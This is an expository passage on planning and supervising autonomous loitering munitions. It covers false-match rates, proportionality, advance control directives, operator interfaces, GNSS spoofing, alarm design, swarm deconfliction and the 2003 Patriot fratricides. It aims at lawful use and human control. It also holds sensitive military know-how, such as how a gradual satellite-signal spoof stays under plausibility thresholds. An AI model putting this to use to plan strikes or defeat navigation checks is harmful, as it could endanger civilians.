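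The limits on area and duration depend on each other. If each munition's sensor covers a strip 500 metres wide (another invented figure), the twelve together search 0.24 square kilometres a second. They can search the whole area in about 21 minutes, or four times in 90 minutes. The later sweeps are useful only because a radar that was silent or absent on the first pass may be transmitting on the next. If intelligence suggests that the crews transmit about every ten minutes, two sweeps may find nearly all the radars, so the commander could halve the flying time.

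The limit on engagements protects against what McFarland calls runaway failure, in which a weapon keeps acting wrongly and nobody can intervene. If the signature library were faulty and there were no limit, all twelve munitions could attack the wrong vehicles. The limit of four caps the damage, provided that engagements are counted across all twelve munitions, but it does not make any single attack more accurate.

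### How many matches would be wrong

Suppose the area contains 4 enemy radars and 200 other vehicles that the munitions will examine. Suppose also that the munitions detect 95% of the radars and wrongly match 1% of the other vehicles, a rate that 300 trials without a false match could not rule out. In one sweep they will on average find 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 radars and mistake 200 × 0.01 = 2 other vehicles for radars, so about a third of the 5.8 matches will be wrong. If the munitions attack the first four matches, on average a little more than one attack will hit something other than a radar.

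The 1% error has a large effect, even though it sounds small, because there are fifty times as many other vehicles as radars, and 1% of those vehicles is half the number of radars. The test report cannot include the ratio of other vehicles to radars because it depends on what is in the valley that day, so the commander has to get it from a survey of the area.

The table shows how the result changes with the commander's choices. All its figures are invented.

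| Choice | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sweep of the whole area | 3.8 | 2.0 | 34% |
| A smaller area with 3 radars and 20 other vehicles | 2.85 | 0.2 | 7% |
| A stricter profile that detects 80% of radars and wrongly matches 0.1% of other vehicles | 3.2 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Four sweeps of the whole area, if errors are independent | 4.0 | 7.9 | 66% |

The commander could make the area smaller by leaving out the main road and the villages. This misses one radar but avoids most of the mistakes. The stricter profile, which might require a second sign besides the vehicle's signal, such as its shape, misses more radars. Cutting the number of engagements from four to two would halve the number of strikes but leave the share of wrong ones about the same.

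In the last row, the munitions examine each vehicle four times. If the errors were independent, about eight of the 200 vehicles would produce a false match. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because a van that looks harmless on the first pass will probably look harmless on the next, so the true figure should lie between two and eight. These extra false matches give the commander a second reason to ask whether the third and fourth sweeps are worth having.

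Consent mode is another remedy. A 21-minute sweep produces about six matches, or one every three or four minutes, so one person has some time to look at each. Because a third of the matches may be wrong, the commander on this mission should not use veto mode over the whole area. Narrowing the area or the profile first would also reduce the number of false matches the operator has to check.

These figures are only as reliable as the trials behind them. If the 1% rate was measured in open country and the true rate among the valley's houses is 5%, one sweep will produce ten false matches, and nearly three in four of all matches will be wrong. The commander cannot calculate a correction because nobody knows the true rate. The staff can run new trials with vehicles like those in the valley, or keep the munitions away from places the trials did not cover.

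### Judging harm for the whole mission

The commander must also judge proportionality before anyone knows where the strikes will fall. The ICRC requires every strike that might happen to be lawful, so the commander cannot approve a mission just because most radars stand in fields and the mission as a whole will do little harm. One practical method is to find the worst place in the area where a radar might stop, such as the yard of a clinic, and ask whether a strike there would be excessive. If it would, the commander excludes the yard and a margin around it, then repeats the test on the next worst place until a strike on the worst remaining place would be acceptable.

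States have long disagreed about how widely to count military advantage, and some assess it for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that a force sending loitering munitions against several radars, as part of one attack on an air-defence system, may consider what each strike contributes to the larger attack. Strikes without such a connection count separately. If friendly aircraft will cross the valley at minute 60, destroying a radar at minute 50 protects them, but destroying it at minute 80 may protect nobody. A commander whose judgement relied on those aircraft should end the mission when they have passed or justify the last half-hour separately.

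The civilian side of the judgement also goes out of date. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that people can decide to use an autonomous weapon further in advance than a traditional one, based on assumptions about future circumstances. The ICRC considers such assumptions more likely to fail when the area is larger, the operation longer and the situation more dynamic. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the long side of the invented area in half an hour, and in that time any of the 200 vehicles could move and others could arrive. A survey from just before launch is therefore fairly accurate during the first sweep but of little use by the fourth.

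The commander could divide the mission into three half-hour periods, with a new survey and a new decision before each, so that the survey in use would never be much more than half an hour old. The munitions would wait outside the area between periods, which uses fuel and gives radar crews time to move. If the staff cannot obtain a new survey, they have no good basis for a second period.

### Who may change the limits

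The operator should be able to shrink the area, shorten the flight or stop an attack without asking anyone, because the usual consequence is that a radar escapes. Only the commander should be able to widen a limit, and only after repeating the relevant check, because the original check doesn't cover the wider limit. Ten more minutes of flight make the survey older, another strip of land contains vehicles that nobody has counted, and another type of radar may need a new weapons review. The commander should not exceed limits that higher headquarters has set.

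If the munitions have made their four attacks and a fifth radar appears at minute 55, the operator will want one more engagement. Before agreeing, the commander needs to know whether the first four attacks hit radars, because a fifth attack by a munition with a faulty library would add to the damage. The commander also needs to consider with the legal adviser whether destroying this radar still offers enough military advantage. If there is no time for both, the limit stays at four.

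### Orders written and justified beforehand

Devitt's advance control directive would bring these decisions together in one document that the commander signs. Devitt lists nine kinds of content:

- a description of the weapon, including its range, sensors and vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is meant for
- the types of mission the directive authorises, with their parameters
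- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and tolerance of risk
- who answers for what, separating functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised
- safety procedures
- what to do about damaged munitions
- the records the weapon must keep

A team of legal, technical and operational experts would help the commander prepare it in simulation, speeding up slow missions and slowing down fast ones until people can follow each decision. The commander who signs would need to know the weapon thoroughly, while senior officers would need to understand the main decision points. Devitt compares this with consent in medicine, where a patient's directive loses force if the doctors gave misleading or insufficient information. By the same reasoning, a commander who saw only "no errors in 300 trials" did not fully understand what they were authorising.

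The main objection also comes from medicine. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. War is at least as unpredictable. In the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green, and a munition cannot depart from a bad plan as officers can.

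Devitt replies that autonomous systems, unlike human beings, can be limited. A commander may be able to plan acceptably for some of their functions, and the machine will not later depart from the agreed plan. The reply is strongest if the directive is a closed list, so that the munition attacks only in the situations described and otherwise holds fire. The commander then has to foresee only the few situations in which an attack is right.

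A closed list works only if the munition can detect when its situation is not on the list. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target by its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If jamming leaves it with image recognition alone, it may no longer have enough grounds to attack and may have to withdraw. That rule is easy to put in a directive because the drone can detect that a confirmation is missing. A munition that senses only radar signals could not follow a rule about clinics, because it has no way to detect them.

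Another objection, from the ICRC, is that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the law also requires people to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

### Go or no-go

Commanders can practise the final decision on invented cases. Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote the scenarios in their UNIDIR compendium without legal answers, so that users can apply their own weapons and rules. In the scenario closest to the invented mission, the state of Alpha wants to destroy a mobile air-defence launcher and its radar in Beta Prime, a crowded enemy city. The crew moves between narrow streets, transmits briefly and imitates civilian communications. Alpha's forces may attack only this system, and only after they have positively identified it. They may not bombard the wider area. If they wait to identify the system more clearly,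 the crew may move deeper into the city.

The scenario has favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of each condition. In the favourable version, readings from several sensors agree on the system's location to within one block, and few civilians are nearby. In the adverse version, rooftop antennas and broadcasting equipment use overlapping frequencies, and homes and traffic are all around. In the uncertain version, decoys are transmitting and the sensor readings conflict.

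The share of matches that are wrong depends heavily on the version. With one real system, five other transmitters on the block, and the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, about one match in twenty is wrong. With 200 other transmitters in the district, about two in three are wrong. The launcher and radar are military by nature in both cases. In the uncertain version, the commander does not know which figure applies and has to plan for the worse one.

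Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether anyone has trained and tested the weapon for dense, cluttered cities, and whether something else, such as a cyber operation, could neutralise the system. In every scenario they also ask whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as another weapon with the same effect. The answers to the second and third questions can rule out an autonomous weapon even if it is lawful in itself. According to the ICRC, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use a feasible alternative if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike.

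On these figures, a commander could reasonably launch in the favourable version, in consent mode and with the area limited to the one block, if the expected harm there was not excessive. In the adverse version the commander should not launch, or at least not with this weapon. The same reasoning supports launching the invented mission under conditions. The commander excludes the road and the villages, uses consent mode, authorises a first period of 30 minutes, and allows at most four engagements in the whole mission.

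The approval should state what would cancel it, such as fog if the testers never flew the munition in fog, a survey that arrives late, or a lost-link setting that differs from the one in the plan. Refusing to launch can also lead to deaths, since a surviving radar may help shoot down the next aircraft. The commander should therefore record the alternatives and why they were better or worse.

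## What the system must report: navigation, targeting and malfunctions

The commander's approval lists conditions that would cancel it, such as fog or a late survey. After launch, the staff can act on those conditions only if they receive a report of them, and most of what they know about twelve distant munitions comes by radio and appears on a screen. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for UNIDIR, describes three properties an interface should support: observability (people can monitor the system's status), predictability (they understand how it behaves) and directability (they can influence it). An operator who receives no reports may still be able to send orders, but has little basis for deciding what to order.

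Each report the system sends should help someone make a decision. For example, it should report engine temperature only if someone would recall a munition because of it. Puscas recounts that researchers who studied reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers relieved them of directly controlling roll, pitch and yaw. The staff of the invented mission likewise need to know where a munition is, what it is about to attack and whether it is working properly.

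### Navigation reports

| Report | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Position, with its uncertainty | Whether the munition is inside the area and clear of excluded places |
| Heading and speed | Where the munition will be when an order reaches it |
| Remaining endurance | Whether it can wait for a second look or a new survey |
| Distance to the nearest boundary | Whether to turn it back |
| Signs of jammed or falsified satellite positioning | Whether to believe the reported position |

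Engineers often express the uncertainty of a position as the radius of a circle that contains the true position 90% of the time. Suppose the map shows munition 7 400 metres inside the boundary, which includes the edges of the villages and the road that the commander excluded, and the radius is 50 metres. If the munition loses satellite positioning and steers by its motion sensors alone, its error grows. If the radius grew by one metre per second, a rate invented for this example, the circle would reach the boundary in just under six minutes. The commander would not see this on the map unless the display drew the circle.

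Puscas uses a standard model of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. For munition 7, the operator perceives a symbol 400 metres from the boundary, comprehends that the munition is heading towards a signal outside the area, and projects that it will cross the boundary in ten seconds. To make that projection, the operator needs the munition's heading and speed as well as its position, and has to assume that the symbol shows where the munition is now.

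### How old the displayed position is

Suppose each munition sends its position every 5 seconds and the message takes 2 seconds to reach the screen. Each position is then 2 seconds old when it appears and 7 seconds old when the next one replaces it. A munition flying at 40 metres per second covers 280 metres in 7 seconds, so it can be up to 280 metres from its symbol on the screen. In general, the greatest distance between the munition and its symbol is the munition's speed multiplied by the sum of the update interval and the delay.

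| Situation | Greatest age | Distance flown since |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, update every 5 seconds | 7 s | 280 m |
| Cruise, one update lost | 12 s | 480 m |
| Cruise, update every second | 3 s | 120 m |
| Dive at 60 m/s, update every 5 seconds | 7 s | 420 m |

Munition 7 may therefore have used 280 of its 400 metres. Subtracting another 50 for uncertainty in its position leaves 70 metres, or less than two seconds of flight. A person cannot prevent the crossing in that time, so the munition's own software has to turn it back.

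More frequent updates reduce the error, but the 2-second delay alone accounts for 80 metres of it. The display can also move the symbol forward along the last reported heading. This works well in straight flight, but if the munition turned back just after its last report, the projected symbol could be nearly 560 metres from it. The display should mark projected positions as estimates. The target may also be moving, and a radar truck driving at 40 kilometres per hour covers almost 80 metres in 7 seconds.

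The staff can see how old a position is if the message includes the time of measurement. STANAG 4586, the NATO standard for communication between control stations and uncrewed aircraft, provides for time stamps in thousandths of a second, and operators must be able to synchronise the clocks. A draft of its third edition also limits the delay for the aircraft's position message to one second. That limit covers only the control station, so a station could comply and still show much older positions because of a slow radio link.

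### Jammed and falsified satellite signals

Jamming drowns out the faint signals of navigation satellites with noise. Spoofing imitates those signals with false ones, so the receiver calculates a wrong position. Jamming is usually easier to notice because the receiver loses its fix or reports lower accuracy, whereas a spoofed receiver may show a steady fix and excellent accuracy.

A command centre therefore needs separate reports of jamming, spoofing and accuracy. ArduPilot, a free autopilot software project, already logs all three and grades jamming and spoofing as none, warning or critical. MAVLink's *Dialect*, a list of message formats under development for small drones, includes a position message, marked as unfinished, that gives the source of the estimate, such as a satellite receiver.

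A system can detect a problem without reporting it to the operator. Notes from a September 2025 developers' call (ArduPilot, 2025) describe a new message about errors, integrity and spoofing in satellite navigation. A developer had put it in a data stream that is off by default. One colleague wanted to send it by default because it sounded important, while another thought the optional stream might suit advanced users, since the main streams already carried a lot. A commander should ask about such settings before launch, because an operator who sees no spoofing warning may not be receiving that stream.

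Under jamming, the operator can let a munition continue on its motion sensors until the circle of uncertainty nears a boundary. If the operator suspects spoofing, they can no longer rely on the reported position to approve an attack, however small the circle is.

### Targeting reports

| Report | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| What the munition detected, where and when | Whether the object lies within the mission limits |
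| Which parts of the target profile it matched, and which it did not | Whether the match has a good reason behind it |
| Confidence, and the conditions in which testers measured it | Whether to seek a second look |
| Sensor image, with its time | Whether a person can confirm the match |
| People or protected objects nearby | Whether the expected harm is acceptable |
| Intention to engage, with the time left to stop it | Whether to approve, veto or abort |
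| Result | Whether to attack again, and whether the munitions are hitting the right things |

The system should report which parts of the target profile an object matched, because a single confidence score can hide a bad match. A munition might give 90% confidence to an object whose signal fits a hostile radar perfectly but whose shape does not fit at all. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate to the expert group wanted the group's text to focus on making a system's performance, behaviour and outputs explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. A short explanation such as "signal matched, shape did not" would point the operator to a particular check.

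The entry for people nearby needs at least three possible values: "seen", "looked and saw none" and "unable to look". If a munition that senses only radar emissions reports "none detected", an operator could easily conclude that no one is there, although no sensor has checked.

A munition cannot report the result of its own strike, because it destroys itself. Its last message comes before impact, and the silence afterwards could mean a hit, a miss or a crash, so another munition or a separate drone has to look at the target. The attack counts towards the limit of four even before the result is known. Otherwise the munitions could begin a fifth attack while the staff were still waiting for the result of an earlier one.

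Complete information can still mislead if the display presents it badly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down. Puscas attributes the mistake partly to an inadequate and overly complex display, which led the controllers to think the aircraft was descending towards the ship when it was not. They also trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much to challenge its identification. A display can make such misreadings less likely by showing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, so that controllers under pressure do not have to work it out from successive altitude readings.

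In the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states are asked to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. Puscas warns against equating "understandable" with simple. Many experts in cognitive engineering think a clean screen hides a weapon's complexity without reducing it. A green light that combines fifteen measurements is easy to read, but the operator cannot tell when one is missing. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that interfaces that hide uncertainty or limit override functions make an operator's intervention more symbolic than substantive. A better interface would show a short summary with its doubtful parts marked and let the operator open the details with one action.

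### Malfunction reports

| Report | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Whether the munition can still apply the whole target profile |
| Navigation fault | Whether it can still keep to the area |
| Weapon fault, such as a warhead that arms too early | Where to send it so that an explosion would harm nobody |
| Communication fault | Whether an order would arrive, and whether lost-link behaviour has begun |
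| Software and signature-library version | Whether the weapons review covers this munition |
| Conditions outside those tested | Whether the commander's approval still holds |

A heartbeat is a short message that a vehicle sends at regular intervals to show that it is still operating. In MAVLink's common message set, it gives the vehicle's type, mode and general system status. A regular heartbeat shows that the computer and radio are working, but it gives little indication of whether the camera is pointing in the right direction. A missing heartbeat could mean a crash, a broken antenna, a hill in the way or jamming, so the operator has to plan for the possibility that the munition is still flying and can still attack.

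Staff check the software and library versions before launch, but a munition that restarts in flight should report them again in case it has loaded different ones.

Puscas says an interface should show a system's modes and boundary conditions, among other cues. To report that it is operating outside the conditions it was tested in, a munition needs the test limits in a form it can compare with its measurements. If testers never flew it in visibility below two kilometres or among more than fifty radio transmitters, its software can flag either condition. It cannot flag conditions it doesn't measure, such as a new kind of decoy.

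### Errors the munition cannot detect by itself

A self-test compares a component's output with what the designers expected. It is good at detecting a dead camera or an empty battery, but it fails when a faulty component produces normal-looking output or when the standard of comparison is itself wrong. A camera knocked five degrees out of line by a hard launch still produces sharp pictures, but its aim is off by almost 90 metres at a range of one kilometre. If an engineer has entered a civilian weather radar in the signature library as hostile, every component works as designed and the munition reports a high-confidence match.

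| Hidden error | What the munition reports | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified satellite signal | Steady position, small uncertainty | Camera view compared with a map; a radar track from outside |
| Camera out of line | Sharp image, no fault | A landmark whose location the staff know |
| Wrong entry in the signature library | Match with high confidence | A second kind of sensor; a list of civilian transmitters |
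| Warhead that did not explode | Nothing after the last message | Another aircraft over the target |

Autopilots already check whether their navigation measurements are plausible. The software predicts what a sensor should measure, then divides the difference between the measurement and the prediction by a threshold. According to docs.rs' *Module mavlink::common*, the documentation of a software library for MAVLink, this ratio should normally stay below 0.5 and only occasionally reach 1.0. Above 1.0, the software rejects the measurement and should notify the user. Suppose the threshold is 60 metres and the satellite receiver gives a position 90 metres from the predicted one. The ratio is 1.5, so the software rejects the position and should notify the operator.

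An attacker can stay below the threshold by shifting the position slowly. If the false signal shifts it by one metre every second, and the software predicts each new position from the last accepted one, the ratio at each step is only about 0.02. The software may be unable to distinguish the shift from a slight change in the wind. After ten minutes, the munition has passed every test but is 600 metres from its reported position.

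A second sensor helps only if whatever deceives the first does not also deceive the second. Two satellite receivers on one munition would both accept a false satellite signal, but a camera that compares the ground with a map would not be affected by it. The same problem arises in target recognition. If two sensors each mistake 1% of non-target vehicles for targets, and their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same vehicle 0.01% of the time. But if a fifth of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a truck disguised as a radar, both will be wrong about 0.2% of the time, roughly 20 times as often. The commander should therefore ask what could deceive both sensors at once before treating their agreement as strong confirmation.

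A fault inside the munition is less likely to mislead an outside observer, such as a ground radar, a reconnaissance drone or soldiers with a view of the valley. The staff can also fly each munition past one of their own transmitters and check whether it reports the transmitter's type and position correctly. This takes a few minutes and can expose a navigation error or a mislabelled signature before the search begins. A second person at the same screen adds much less, because both see the same wrong data. In a paper on accidents with autonomous weapons, UNIDIR suggested that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

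### How one fault spreads

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) point out in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that linked components can pass errors from one to the next. The cause is hard to find afterwards because the components do not always depend on one another in direct or linear ways.

Suppose spoofing has shifted munition 7's reported position by 600 metres when it detects a radar. The munition calculates the target's location from its own position, so the calculated location is also off by 600 metres. The command centre's software looks up that location on the map and finds an open field inside the area, with no clinic nearby, so it estimates little civilian harm. The radar actually stands in a village outside the boundary, and the munition will dive there because it homes on the radar's emissions.

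The operator now sees three reassuring entries: inside the area, no protected objects, low expected harm. All three depend on the same satellite fix, though they look independent. If the display recorded what each entry depends on, a spoofing warning would turn all three to "unknown" at once, and the operator would not have to remember the connection during an engagement. The camera image could also reveal the error, since it would show houses where the map shows a field.

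### Routine reports, exceptions and alarms

Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect human supervisors to stay constantly alert, so software has to sort the reports by urgency.

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A position well inside the area | Software updates the map and stores the message |
| Exception | Endurance lower than planned; visibility close to the tested limit | Operator looks and decides whether anything needs to change |
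| Alarm | Intention to engage; unexpected arming; a boundary crossing | Operator acts at once |

The NATO standard similarly separates advisories, cautions and warnings. An advisory is something the crew must know about, but not immediately. A caution indicates a potentially dangerous condition that they must know about immediately but need not act on immediately. For the invented mission, advisories and cautions would both count as exceptions. An alarm should state the action required, because an operator can respond to "munition 7: turn back or end flight" several seconds faster than to "navigation error 14".

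If every important value has an alarm, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose the software monitors 20 values on each of the twelve munitions, 240 in all, and each value sets off a false alarm only once every ten hours. That produces 24 false alarms an hour, or 36 during the 90-minute mission. If two real emergencies also occur, only one alarm in nineteen is real. At 20 seconds each, the false alarms take up 12 minutes of the operator's time. An operator who has dismissed eighteen in a row will probably examine the next one less carefully.

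Alarms also come in bursts. If jamming begins over the valley, each munition may report a lost satellite fix, a growing position error and a weak radio link, producing 36 alarms within seconds. The operator needs one alarm that names the probable common cause and lists the munitions affected. Otherwise, the operator could miss an intention-to-engage message from munition 4.

Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but misses some real faults. The software could instead wait until a value has been abnormal for three seconds, which would filter out brief disturbances but let the weapon fly another 120 metres before the alarm. That delay is acceptable for a falling battery voltage but not for a warhead that has armed unexpectedly. The staff should set these thresholds in rehearsals, by counting the false alarms and how many planted faults the operator misses.

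### What existing message standards leave out

STANAG 4586 is meant to let one country's control station work with another country's uncrewed aircraft. The draft of its third edition covers much of the navigation and fault catalogue, with messages for the aircraft's motion, waypoints, subsystem alerts and a heartbeat signal. NATO (2017) has since issued a newer edition.

The draft covers targeting in much less detail. Its weapon status message can report whether a weapon is ready, armed or failed, where the current target is, whether the weapon is cleared for release and how many weapons remain. It has no field for why an object matched a target profile, how confident the match is, or whether people are nearby. The corresponding command message lets the operator arm, launch or jettison a weapon. Both messages are better suited to an aircraft from which a person releases a weapon at a chosen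 target than to a munition that selects its own target.

Elsewhere, the draft lists data that can accompany images, including the estimated horizontal and vertical error of a target's location, but it doesn't mark those error estimates among the items it suggests implementing. Although the draft contains the two weapon messages, it says that common formats for weapons delivery "are not currently defined" and leaves manufacturers to use their own. A command centre that buys munitions from two companies may therefore receive confidence scores that mean different things.

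The standard does not guarantee that status reports arrive, either. Control stations and aircraft can exchange regular updates without acknowledgement, and a lost update is not sent again because a newer one will soon replace it. This makes sense for position reports, but if a message announcing an intention to engage is lost, the operator could lose the only chance to veto the attack. The munition should repeat this message until the command centre confirms receipt.

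The draft also sets no ergonomic requirements, so a station can meet the standard with a display as confusing as the one on the Vincennes. A commander who learns that a system complies with STANAG 4586 still needs to ask about its targeting reports, alarms and screen design.

### The price of transmitting

Every radio transmission can help an enemy locate its source. The crew of an air-defence radar may well work alongside units that listen for such signals, and a munition that reports every five seconds gives those units many chances to locate it. Radio capacity is also scarce when twelve munitions share one link and the enemy is jamming part of the spectrum. On this view, requiring many reports makes the munitions easier to shoot down and so defeats the purpose of the mission.

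The objection applies much more to images than to status reports. Suppose the shared link carries 100,000 bits per second. If each of the twelve munitions sends a 100-byte status message every five seconds, the messages use about 2% of the link's capacity, and each takes 8 milliseconds to send. A single 50-kilobyte image takes four seconds, during which nothing else gets through. Continuous video from even one munition would need far more capacity than the link has.

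The staff can reduce both exposure and traffic in several ways:

- Munitions send images only after a match, cropped to the object and its surroundings.
- They send short bursts through a directional antenna to a relay aircraft behind friendly lines.
- They answer requests for detailed status but do not send it unprompted, a method that STANAG 4586 uses to save bandwidth.
- They send only exceptions and alarms during the search, with a heartbeat once a minute.

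If a munition reports its position only once a minute, its symbol on the map can be 62 seconds old and almost 2.5 kilometres from its actual position. The commander might accept this over empty ground if the munition's own software enforces the boundary. But if the munition crashes between reports, the staff could take up to a minute to find out. Once a munition has a match, it should therefore send updates every second until the operator has decided.

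A munition can receive and obey an abort order without transmitting, but the operator would not know which munition needed the order or whether it had arrived. Consent mode rules out complete silence because the munition must send a targeting report before each attack and wait for an answer. In the invented mission, it would have to send at least one burst with an image for each proposed attack, when it is probably closest to enemy receivers. If the commander judges even that too dangerous, consent mode is not available, and without it the expected share of false matches rules out searching the whole area.

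## Following and coordinating many systems at once

The command centre combines the munitions' reports with information from other units, intelligence staff and aid organisations in a shared operating picture, a common map of who and what is in the area. Even if twelve munitions all report accurately, staff may not be able to tell from those reports alone whether two of them have found the same radar, or whether the lorry beside it belongs to a friendly patrol. Everyone involved in the mission should see the same version of the picture.

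### One picture from many sources

| Layer | Usual source | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Own munitions | Their status reports | A position is old or falsified |
| Other friendly forces | Their headquarters, vehicle trackers, identification signals | A unit moves early, or its tracker fails |
| Civilians | Drone surveys, aid organisations | People move after the survey |
| Protected sites, such as clinics | Lists that staff keep with the legal adviser | A new clinic is missing |
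| Suspected targets | Munitions and other sensors | One radar appears twice, or two appear as one |

These layers differ in age. A munition's position may be seven seconds old, a friendly convoy's ten minutes and the list of clinics a month. At 40 kilometres per hour, the convoy could have travelled almost seven kilometres since its last report, yet its symbol looks as current as the munition's unless the display shows the age of each entry. Marking the stretch of road the convoy could have reached by now would also help.

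Two linked systems may not exchange all the information staff need. In November 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had two teams run robot swarms in the same mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that one team could see the other's vehicles on its display but not what they were doing, and that every battery appeared either completely full or completely empty. The organisers kept the swarms apart by giving each team half the town.

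### Keeping the munitions apart

The staff of the invented mission can divide their 20 by 15 kilometre area in the same way, into twelve squares of 5 by 5 kilometres, one for each munition. At the outer edge, they can agree with neighbouring units on a strip that both sides stay out of. A munition that flies straight at the boundary at 40 metres per second and then banks at 30 degrees travels about 280 metres further in that direction before it is flying parallel to the boundary. With a position error of 50 metres, the strip has to be at least 330 metres wide. If friendly aircraft have to cross the valley, the staff can separate them from the munitions by height or time.

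Radar signals cross the boundaries between squares, so two munitions in neighbouring squares may detect the same radar and both dive at it. That would use two of the four permitted engagements, and the second strike might kill people who had come to help the wounded. To prevent this, the command centre keeps a single list of targets, and each munition may attack only the targets assigned to it there.

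The software first has to work out how many radars there are. Suppose two munitions report signals 60 metres apart, and each location has an uncertainty of 50 metres. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(50² + 50²), or about 71 metres, so the two reports could easily describe one radar. If they were 400 metres apart, they would almost certainly describe two. But a truck can drive more than 300 metres in 30 seconds, so if the reports came 30 seconds apart, the staff would need another observation to be sure. Until then, the software should treat a doubtful pair as one target, because letting a radar escape is usually better than striking the same place twice.

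Vehicles can also obstruct one another without colliding. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes the difficulty of launching 250 aerial and ground vehicles from a small zone. Errors in satellite positioning made tight spacing risky, and blocked vehicles could not carry out their tasks. The munitions could have the same problem when they wait together outside the search area.

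### Recognising friendly forces

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is an automatic radio exchange in which a ground station or aircraft sends a request and a transponder on another aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the requesting station or aircraft may not have the right codes.

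Many ground vehicles have no transponder, so the staff depend on other units to report the vehicles' positions. This matters in the invented mission if friendly forces have air-defence radars nearby. If both armies use the same model, the target profile fits both, and only location distinguishes a friendly radar from a hostile one. The staff should exclude the area around every friendly radar within the munitions' reach and ask its crew to report any move in advance.

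### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units made eleven engagements. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

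The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

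The British board of inquiry found several contributing failures. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes that might have identified the aircraft anyway. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

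The board, which had access to witness statements, said the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

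US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings are more useful to a command centre because they identify several other points at which someone could have prevented the shot.

On 2 April a second Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air defence command centre, which also classified the aircraft's track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three groups of operators increasingly confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which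 killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had too little contact with other units, while the units that shot down the F/A-18 were in contact and reinforced one another's error. A shared picture therefore has to show where each judgement came from. Two batteries of the same type do not provide independent confirmation, and neither do two sensors that the same disguise can deceive. A report from an airborne radar, or from the Navy, which knew where its aircraft were, would have been much stronger evidence than the second battery's agreement.

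In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, examined all three cases and identified three general shortfalls. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. The American air-defence systems did not share and match their information as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

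With that ratio, the lack of a transponder reply is a poor reason to fire. If one friendly transponder in a hundred had failed to reply (a hypothetical rate), there would have been 40 friendly flights without a reply for every enemy missile. The software also checked an aircraft's speed, height and direction, which made mistakes less likely, but the Tornado met those criteria too.

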